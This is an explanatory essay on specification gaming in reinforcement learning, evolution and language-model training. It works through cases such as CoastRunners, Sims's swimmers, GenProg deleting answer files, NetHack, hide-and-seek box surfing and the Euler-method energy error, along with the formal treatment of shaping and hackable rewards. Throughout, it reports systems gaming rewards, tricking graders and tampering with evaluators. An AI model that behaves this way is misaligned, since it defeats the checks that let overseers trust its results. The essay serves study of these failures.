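# Wrong Objectives, Simulator Bugs and Fooled Evaluators: Three Kinds of Specification Gaming

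## What an optimizer is given: an objective, an environment and an evaluator

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a task as its designers specified it without achieving the outcome they intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined the term in nearly those words in *Specification gaming* (2020), and had collected around 60 examples from artificial intelligence research. Many researchers call it reward hacking. The examples go back to the 1990s, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the behaviour in all the frontier models tested, meaning the most capable language models of the day.

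OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The program learned to score points by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same three targets, without needing to finish the race. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), includes two older cases. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world, found swimmers that drew "free energy" from errors in the physics code by twitching small body parts very fast. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, produced a candidate that deleted the files of correct answers, and the test function then gave it a perfect score.

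All of these scored well without doing what their designers wanted, but the causes differ. The CoastRunners game ran as its makers built it and counted the points correctly, but points were the wrong objective. Sims chose a sensible objective, but the simulated water didn't behave like water. GenProg's objective of matching the correct answers was sound and the computer worked normally, but the check had nothing left to compare.

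### Optimizers, environments and evaluators

An optimizer is a process that searches for behaviour with a high score. Evolutionary algorithms do this by imitating breeding. Such an algorithm copies a population of candidate designs with small random changes, scores each candidate's performance using a fitness function, and keeps the better-scoring ones as parents of the next generation. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants a legged robot to have a stable gait. The engineer might measure how far the robot walks before it falls, and breed from the controllers that went farthest.

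Reinforcement learning usually improves a single candidate, called a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A reward function serves as the fitness function and can give rewards at every step, not only at the end. The algorithm tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and changes the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

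Developers now also train large language models this way, after the models have learned from text. The model is the policy, and its actions include writing, running code and clicking buttons. An AI agent built on such a model can also optimize with its weights fixed, by attempting a task, reading the test results and revising its work until the tests pass.

The environment is everything that determines what happens after an action. For a physical robot, this includes the floor, the motors and gravity; for a coding agent, it includes the operating system and the files. Often the environment is a simulator, a program that computes what would happen. Researchers like simulators because simulated physics can run much faster than real time, which lets them run many more generations of evolution. But Lehman and colleagues note that simulated physics rarely matches the real world exactly.

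The evaluator is whatever reads the result and returns the score. It is easy to confuse with the objective in a small program, where the same few lines of code may both state the objective and do the scoring. The two are easier to tell apart when scoring requires evidence that the objective was met. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that finishes by announcing that it has booked the flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. An evaluator that read only the announcement would pass an agent that had booked nothing.

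The evaluator can be code, another language model or a person, and each has weaknesses. Code costs little to run and is consistent, but it can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. A language model can grade open-ended work but may score the same answer differently each time. Some mistakes count against the agent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Such errors waste good work, but specification gaming comes from undeserved high scores, because an optimizer moves away from low ones.

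### One step of training

In each training cycle, the optimizer proposes behaviour, the environment produces a result, the evaluator gives the result a numerical score, and the optimizer shifts toward behaviour that scored higher.

In the legged robot example, the evolutionary algorithm produces a hundred controllers, each slightly different from its parent. The simulator runs every controller and records the position of the robot's body at each moment. The evaluator calculates the distance covered from this record, such as 3.2 metres for one controller and 0.4 metres for another. The algorithm drops the weak controller, copies the strong one with new random changes, and repeats the process.

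The cycle for a language model is similar. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe a typical coding task. The model receives a software project with a failing set of tests. It reads files, edits them and runs commands, then a grader runs the tests and returns a score, and the training algorithm updates the weights. Some algorithms have the model attempt the same task many times and favour the higher-scoring attempts. With these algorithms, the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least occasionally, for instance once in 64 or 128 attempts.

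That arrangement leaves a lot of room for gaming. If only one attempt in 128 scores, and it did so by tricking the grader, the algorithm can reinforce only the trick. The same interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of a good training task.

### Notation

A few symbols make the parts easier to keep separate. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, sets out the standard ones:

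- s is a state, a full description of the world at one moment, and a is an action.
- π(a | s) is the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition function, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward function, the number paid for that step.

A run from start to finish is a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). Its probability depends on the policy and the environment together:

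P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states, and the product runs over all the steps. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the return. Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a point now counts for more than a point later. The expected return J is the average return over all the trajectories that the policy might produce:

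J(π) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The optimizer searches for the policy π* with the highest J. Evolution fits the same scheme, with a candidate design in place of π and its fitness in place of the return.

J depends on both P and R, so it helps to write it as J(π; P, R). P determines which trajectories are likely, and R determines what each is worth. Suppose a simulated robot can either walk, which covers 5 metres, or slide, which covers 1 metre on a floor with proper friction. If R rewards each metre covered, walking scores 5 and sliding scores 1. If an error in the friction code lets the slide continue for 20 metres, sliding scores 20 and becomes the better choice, even though R has not changed.

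The standard notation has no symbol for the evaluator, and sources differ on where the reward comes from. In OpenAI's course, the environment supplies it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that computes its own reward by comparing its state with its goal. *REALab* (2020), a paper on agents that tamper with their feedback, points out that the usual framework uses a single reward both as the measure of how well a policy performs the task and as the feedback that trains it. The framework assumes that the agent cannot influence its own feedback, and using one reward for both purposes is harmless as long as that holds.

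Real systems do not always meet that condition. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out that the reward function in use is typically a program on a nearby computer. An agent's actions may affect that program's source code, inputs or stored files.

### Intended, written and running

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, the number the agent receives. The reward as the designers wrote it is a third layer between these two. The environment and the evaluator also have three layers: what the designers intended, what they wrote, and what the code does when it runs.

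Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, imagine a household robot whose designers want everything in the house put where it belongs, but reward it for minimizing visible clutter. The robot might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Suppose also that the robot trains in a simulated house and that a program scores it from a camera image.

| Component | Intended | Written | Running |
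|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Everything in its proper place | As little visible clutter as possible | One point off for each loose object in view |
| Environment | A house where solid things stay solid | Physics code with rules for collisions | A mug passes through a cupboard wall if the robot pushes hard enough |
| Evaluator | A true count of the clutter in view | Code that counts loose objects in the camera image | A count of zero when a cloth covers the lens |

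The designers want a policy for which J(π; P_intended, R_intended) is high, but the optimizer raises J(π; P_running, R_running), where R_running stands for the scores the evaluator actually returns. Specification gaming happens when a policy scores high on the running measure but low on the intended one.

### Three kinds of fault

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the designers intended and the objective they wrote. Even when that objective is implemented and measured correctly, it rewards something they did not want. The robot that hides a cup under the table has reduced the visible clutter, so it would earn the same points with a flawless simulator and camera.

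A simulator bug is a fault in the environment's code that makes it behave differently from how its designers intended. If the robot clears the floor by forcing mugs through a cupboard wall, the count of loose objects may be accurate, but the robot could not have cleared the floor that way in the house the designers meant to simulate.

In an evaluator exploit, behaviour scores well without meeting even the written objective, because the evaluator misreads the result or something has interfered with the evaluator. The cloth over the lens, for example, leaves all the clutter in the room. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on automatic checkers for language-model training, gives an example of misreading without interference, in which a checker runs only the tests the model can see and so can reward code that does not do its job. GenProg's missing answer files are a case of interference,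 which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls "reward tampering".

All of this counts as specification gaming only if "specification" is understood broadly. A program that deletes the correct answers satisfies the specification as implemented in the test function, even though it disobeys an instruction to match those answers. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment as well as the reward in the specification, and they observe that any specification has to exist somewhere physical, in a computer's memory or in a person's head.

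The distinction helps designers decide what to fix. Dharna and colleagues divide their cases between flawed rewards and badly constrained environments. They note that a flawed reward generally calls for a new one, while a gap in the environment usually calls for repairs. For example, better collision code will not stop a robot from hiding cups under the table, because the fault is in the reward.

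"Bug" may not be the right word for every case. In ordinary programming, a bug is code that does something other than what its author meant, as with the faulty cupboard wall. The word fits CoastRunners poorly because the game awarded points as its makers had planned. The mistake was OpenAI's assumption that points would reflect progress in the race.

It is also unclear whether the distinction makes any difference to the optimizer. The evolutionary algorithm that breeds walking robots receives only a distance for each controller, so it treats 20 metres of sliding on faulty friction the same as 20 metres of walking. The distinction may matter for a language-model agent, which can sometimes read the test code and work out how the grader will score it.

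## Cases where the objective was wrong

CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, is the best-known case of reward misspecification. Most players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark for systems that play racing games.

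The three targets in the lagoon reappeared after each hit, and the agent learned to time its circles to reach each one just as it came back. The boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average about 20 percent more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

The reappearing targets matter as much as the scoring rule. If each target had given points only once, the boat would soon have run out of points to collect in the lagoon. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle on a track with no lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places. They conclude that designers have to judge a reward function together with the environment it will run in.

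### Height and speed

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one within a 7.5-second attempt. The researchers added smaller rewards for the steps along the way. The final scheme gave 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for a completed stack. They reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

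While the researchers were designing these rewards, the arm learned several ways to collect them without stacking. It gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. It also held on to the brick indefinitely, because letting go would end the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. In one version, it flipped the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and turning the brick upside down raises that face without stacking the brick.

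Popov and colleagues blame the flip on "the wrong reference point on the brick", which leaves some doubt about the kind of mistake. If they had decided to reward the height of the bottom face, the written objective was wrong. If they had meant to reward the height of the whole brick and chose the wrong point while coding, the objective was sound but the program implemented it incorrectly. Krakovna and colleagues treat the mistake as a wrong objective.

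Karl Sims had a similar problem when he evolved virtual creatures to move on land. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but according to Lehman and colleagues, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. The simulated physics was right, since a tall body stores potential energy that turns into speed as it falls. Sims dealt with the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

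Peter Krcah, who built on this work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible. The first fitness function measured the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity. It usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. But it occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still, because a tower's centre of gravity is already high.

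Krcah then changed the measure to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a tower standing still would score nothing. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. They were extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. When Krcah watched them move, he saw that instead of jumping, each creature kicked the foot of its pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

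A real jump raises the centre of gravity and lifts the feet, so the intended behaviour would have scored well on both of Krcah's measures, but easier behaviours also scored well. Lehman and colleagues consider this the most common way that digital evolution surprises its users. Often the designer has left out something that seemed too obvious to state. In one of their examples, an evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system that met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as two earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

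### NetHack

Designers may have little choice but to use a measure they know is imperfect. NetHack, first released in 1987, is a text-based dungeon game in which the player must go down through about 50 levels, find an amulet and bring it back to the surface, which players call ascension. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that received 631 submissions. The organizers ranked programs by how many times they ascended, then by median game score, then by mean game score. No program came close to ascending, so they all tied at zero on the first criterion and the median score decided the ranking.

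The organizers had some evidence that score correlates with good play. A player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, but human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million. They also knew, however, that some experts try to win with the lowest score they can.

Every program had to play all of the game's character types, including weak ones such as tourists and healers, whose low scores pulled the median down. Several programs kept their characters on the top levels, away from the more dangerous monsters. This protected the weak ones, but it's probably also why so many starved, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food. Some programs quit once they had reached a certain score. The winner's median was 5,300, a little above beginner level.

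Accounts differ on who did the gaming. Dharna and colleagues write that agents learned to camp on the early levels and repeatedly kill monsters there. Hambro and colleagues, who ran the contest, write that the teams intentionally restricted play to the top levels. The three best programs overall were hand-written and had learned nothing by trial and error, so programmers watching a leaderboard did at least some of the optimizing. The objective had the same fault either way. Tampering is unlikely because the organizers ran the game and the scoring code separately from the contestants' programs, so no program could alter them.

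### Reward shaping

Designers used score as a proxy for ascension partly because ascension is too rare for agents to learn from. When success is this rare, designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. The 0.25 reward for lifting a brick is one example. Krakovna and colleagues describe the rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners as another, although according to OpenAI, hitting targets was how the game itself awarded points.

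Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. Dharna and colleagues report that in a benchmark based on StarCraft II, agents that earned points for damage let enemy shields recharge to damage them again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

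F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent then trains on R + F instead of R.

Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and a boat travels around a loop through three points, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 5. For comparison with this bonus, suppose also that each point has a target that gives a reward of 1 for every hit and reappears before the next lap.

| Move | Potential-based bonus | Reappearing target |
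|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 |
| B to C | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |
| C to A | 0 − 5 = −5 | 1 |
| One lap | 0 | 3 |
| Ten laps | 0 | 30 |

Around any closed loop, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the bonuses sum to zero whatever numbers the designer picked. The boat gains points by moving towards the goal and loses the same number when it returns, but it earns points from the targets on every lap. If finishing the race were worth 20 points in total, seven laps would already be worth more.

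The cancelling also works with discounting, provided that one adds up the whole run. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses come to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because all the terms in between cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, the first term disappears. It also shrinks to nothing in a run that goes on for ever, so long as the potentials are bounded. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and is therefore the same for every policy. Subtracting the same amount from every policy leaves their ranking unchanged.

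Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change except rescaling the reward can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* offers a way to understand the result. Some algorithms keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. With these algorithms, a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials built into its estimates. The potential is in effect a first guess that experience can correct.

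This guarantee only preserves the ranking of policies under R, whatever R is. If R is the CoastRunners score, adding a potential-based bonus still leaves circling the lagoon ranked above racing. The method would not have helped Sims either, because falling over earned high fitness on the basic measure. Engineers also don't always use the method where it would help. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards without the guarantee.

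### Hackable pairs of rewards

A potential-based bonus keeps the ranking of policies exactly as it was. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider what happens when the reward used in training, which they call the proxy, ranks policies differently from the true reward. Their definition uses the expected return J. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

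J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each. The proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen gets a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. If it cleans only the attic, both returns are 1. This switch raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

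A proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable. If it rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic and scores 1 on both measures. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten, so it scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The first robot scores higher on the proxy, but the owner should prefer the second.

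Skalse and colleagues prove that when a set of policies includes every policy that acts partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. For a finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, an unhackable proxy always exists for which neither condition holds, though a designer may not think of it.

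The result means that almost every proxy is hackable in principle, including many that have caused no trouble. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the definition doesn't take into account how likely the optimizer is to find the bad policy. It also counts pairs in which no training run would ever reach the policy with the lower proxy return and higher true return. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and suggest versions that allow for small differences or for probabilities.

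The definition also holds the environment fixed, so both returns come from the same transition function P and only the reward changes. In a simulator bug, such as the faulty friction that lets the robot slide 20 metres, P is wrong but the reward may be exactly what its designers wanted. Comparing that reward with itself can never give a hackable pair, since the same return cannot both rise and fall. Writing a "true" reward that gives no reward for sliding would treat a fault in the simulator as a fault in the reward. To describe simulator bugs, the definition would have to compare two environments as well as two rewards.

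### More capable optimizers

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weaker algorithm can end up closer to what its designers intended, because it misses the intricate solution that a better one finds to score well on the proxy reward but not the true one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the first systematic study of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the neural network, the length of training, how finely the agent could choose its actions and how much noise there was in its observations.

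The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Skalse and colleagues counted this kind of hacking in five of the nine settings. Pan and colleagues found capability thresholds in four settings where the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward falls sharply. They call these thresholds phase transitions.

In one traffic experiment, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone, but used high average speed as a proxy and rewarded the agent for that. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, because merging slowed down the many cars already on the highway. Stopping raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived.

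Such a threshold has no general value, since it depended on the environment and on which ability the researchers varied. Below the threshold, the proxy and the true reward may rise together, so tests on a weaker agent can be reassuring. The designers then learn that their objective was wrong only when a more capable agent reaches the point where the two diverge.

These networks were small by current standards, and later work on language models describes a failure that is less dramatic and harder to notice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that early in training, a high proxy reward goes with better answers. As training pushes the model towards less familiar kinds of output, the score comes to depend mostly on superficial features that used to accompany quality. The model can usually still do the task, but it learns to look good under evaluation without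 giving people what they wanted.

### Repairs, and why the fault leaves the simulator

Designers usually rewrite the objective once someone has seen the trick. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face of the red brick be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. Hambro and colleagues propose that future NetHack contests reward particular achievements instead of points. But a new objective can rule out one trick and allow another, as with Krcah's tower and pole.

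Popov and colleagues also found a way to train the arm with only a reward for stacking the bricks. They began each attempt at a random point along the path of an arm that could already do the task, instead of always starting with both bricks on the table. Some attempts therefore started with the brick almost in place, so the arm could discover the reward by chance. In every training run, the arm learned the task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Using only the final reward left no intermediate rewards to exploit, but the method needs a demonstrator or a partly trained controller.

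For cases like CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested that agents could imitate human players, receive some human feedback, or learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is usually to finish. It also noted that the last approach could go wrong, since an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might conclude that leaving the road is never very serious.

Another approach is to accept that the objective is imperfect and limit how hard the system optimizes it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several such proposals. Skalse and colleagues recommend either limiting optimization or restricting which policies the system can adopt. They also advise developers who train on a learned reward to test the resulting policy before deploying it. Pan and colleagues' thresholds suggest that a limit that is safe for one system may not be safe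 for a more capable one.

A more accurate simulator would not solve any of these problems. A walking robot that depends on faulty friction code will probably fail on a real floor, which exposes the mistake. But a tall machine with Sims's objective would still topple under real gravity, and a real arm can still turn a brick upside down. People can make the same mistake without a simulator. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

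A faulty reward may already have affected a product in public use. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT developed what looked like an obsession with goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) relays OpenAI's explanation, which starts with a reward model (a program trained to score answers) that the company built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona.

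## Cases where the simulated world was broken

When a simulator has a bug, a sensible objective and an accurate score can still reward the wrong behaviour. A physics simulator has to divide time into steps, detect when objects touch, store every quantity in limited memory and keep objects inside the area it models. A mistake in any of these can make some odd behaviour score far higher than it would in the world the designers intended.

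Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time because ordinary behaviour rarely triggers them. An optimizer often finds them quickly because it tries thousands of unusual behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging" and consider it useful, since it exposes faults that would otherwise have stayed in the code.

### Sims's swimmers and the Euler method

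Karl Sims's twitching swimmers gained their free energy from the way the simulator calculated movement. At first, the simulator used the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate movement in steps. At each step, this method treats an object's current velocity and acceleration as constant until the next step. This is nearly true when an object moves slowly and smoothly, but much less so when it keeps changing direction, because the force on it has changed by the end of the step.

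Consider a body part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, without friction. It has position x and velocity v, and its acceleration is −ω²x, where ω is larger for a faster swing. With steps of length h, the Euler method calculates the next position and velocity as

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and in reality it stays constant. Putting the new position and velocity into this formula gives

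E′ = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²]

When one multiplies out the brackets, the terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv cancel. What remains is

E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E

Every step of the Euler method therefore adds energy, wherever the part is in its swing. On a graph of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle whose radius increases with the energy. Each Euler step follows a tangent to the circle, so it always ends slightly outside it.

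| hω | Energy multiplied at each step by | Energy after 100 steps, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | about 2.7 times |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | about 50 times |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | about 5,500 times |

If h stays the same, all three rows cover the same amount of simulated time. Swinging three times as fast therefore leaves the part with about 2,000 times as much energy.

Sims's creatures also had muscles driving their joints and water resisting their movement, so these figures don't measure what the swimmers gained. But they explain why evolution favoured very fast twitching. They may also explain why the creatures twitched small parts, which could change direction more quickly because muscle strength in Sims's simulator grew with a part's cross-section, while mass grew with its volume.

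Shorter steps reduce the error but don't remove it. Starting from hω = 0.3, halving the step and taking 200 steps instead of 100 doubles the computation and cuts the gain from about 5,500 times to about 86 times. Sims switched to a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step length accordingly. Lehman and colleagues report that after such repairs, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

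### Collisions

Simulated objects are numbers, so nothing stops them from occupying the same space unless the program checks for overlaps and pushes the objects apart. Both steps can fail. Some of the creatures that Sims evolved for jumping knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

Cheney and colleagues had a related problem when they evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and used shorter steps for them than for robots with few cells.

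Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. The simulation's time steps were so long that the robots' lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the program detected a collision. The program then applied an upward force to correct the overlap, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

Suppose a cell moves downwards at 1 metre per second and the corrective force works like a spring. Before the program reacts, the cell can sink 1 millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second, or 10 millimetres in a step of a hundredth. A real spring would have slowed the cell on the way down, but the simulated spring appears already compressed, which gives the cell free energy. The energy in a spring grows with the square of the compression, so the longer step can give the cell 100 times as much.

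In *NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives* (NERO), a video game released in 2005, players trained teams of robots that evolved during the game. Players could place walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine NERO used. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to go around the walls.

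### An aircraft brake with no force

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design the control software for a brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but gently. The score depended partly on the forces on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, and smaller forces scored better.

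Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it found nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. Some solutions produced a force too large for the computer to store. Lehman and colleagues write that the number rolled over to zero, as a mechanical mileage counter does after its highest reading. The simulator then recorded no force and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

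This error gave good scores to extreme solutions that should have scored badly. Below the overflow, more force made the score worse, so a designer who tested only moderate values would have seen the simulator behave correctly. Feldt later proposed using evolution deliberately to find software bugs, and Lehman and colleagues credit the work with helping to start the field of search-based software engineering.

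### Hide-and-seek and missing limits

Some simulators run exactly as their programmers wrote them but lack a rule that everyone took for granted. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

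In early versions, the play area had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders always won by using their head start to grab a wall and run away with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. In an OpenAI list of surprising behaviours, reproduced by the technology site Packt Hub, hiders ran off endlessly with a box, but only "in rare cases". The researchers added walls around the play area and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

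Hiders first learned to build shelters from boxes. Seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area before building. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after about 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing.

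Box surfing worked because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this whether or not the agent was touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore move the box along with itself. A person standing on a real box would have no floor to push against. Baker and colleagues left the behaviour in and counted it as one of six stages of strategy. The hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before building a shelter.

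The agents also exploited the collision code. Hiders pushed ramps into the corner of the play area at a certain angle, which sent the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers found they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, said it had not known that its environment supported some of the strategies.

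Other optimizers have exploited missing limits that had nothing to do with physics. Dharna and colleagues report that agents in the StarCraft II benchmark learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, then took over and fought the battle for them. In a 1997 student competition for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, an evolved program won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

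### Broken code, stretched approximations and missing limits

People call all of these simulator bugs, but they need different repairs.

| What went wrong | Examples | Usual repair | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code departed from its design | Creatures thrown into the air by touching corners; robots walking up walls; a huge force recorded as zero | Correct the faulty calculation | Other errors may remain |
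| An approximation was used outside its range | The Euler method with fast twitching; long time steps for small soft robots | Use shorter steps or a better method, or exclude extreme designs | Slower simulation or fewer possible designs |
| Nobody wrote a necessary limit | Running away forever; moving without touching the ground; leaving the controlled area in StarCraft II | Add a boundary or a rule | Designers usually learn which rule is missing only after seeing the trick |

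Simulator bugs are the easiest of the three kinds to describe. The code returns zero where the programmer intended a force, or lets robots climb a wall that was meant to be solid. Correcting the calculation takes little work and doesn't affect behaviour that never depended on the error.

An approximation, by contrast, is something the programmer chooses. Sims's simulator followed the Euler method correctly, and the method was good enough for ordinary swimming. Every simulator has to simplify something, so programmers can't remove approximation entirely. They can try to keep its errors small over the range of behaviour the optimizer can reach, which may be much wider than the range they tested.

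To repair the simulator, Cheney and colleagues changed how it calculated the time step, increased the damping when a robot touched the ground and raised the minimum size of a robot. The last change excluded the robots that had received the longest time steps, but it did not make the physics more accurate.

Checking a simulator's code for faulty lines will not reveal a missing limit. The play area in hide-and-seek had no boundary because nobody had written one. Similarly, an algorithm searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point because the physicists' energy model did not rule that out.

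These categories overlap. When an agent pushes a ramp through a wall, the cause might be a programming error, but it's more likely that the simulator's approximation of physics broke down, because a simulator that keeps objects apart with limited forces can fail when something pushes hard enough.

### Learned simulators

All these simulators were written by hand, and researchers often can't write one for the problem they care about. A core assumption of the doctoral thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is that perfect simulators are too expensive to build for real-world problems. Researchers can instead train a neural network on recordings of the world to predict what will happen next. They call such a network a world model, and an optimizer can practise inside it as in any other simulator.

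In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a learned simulation of a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next set of 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely inside the simulated game.

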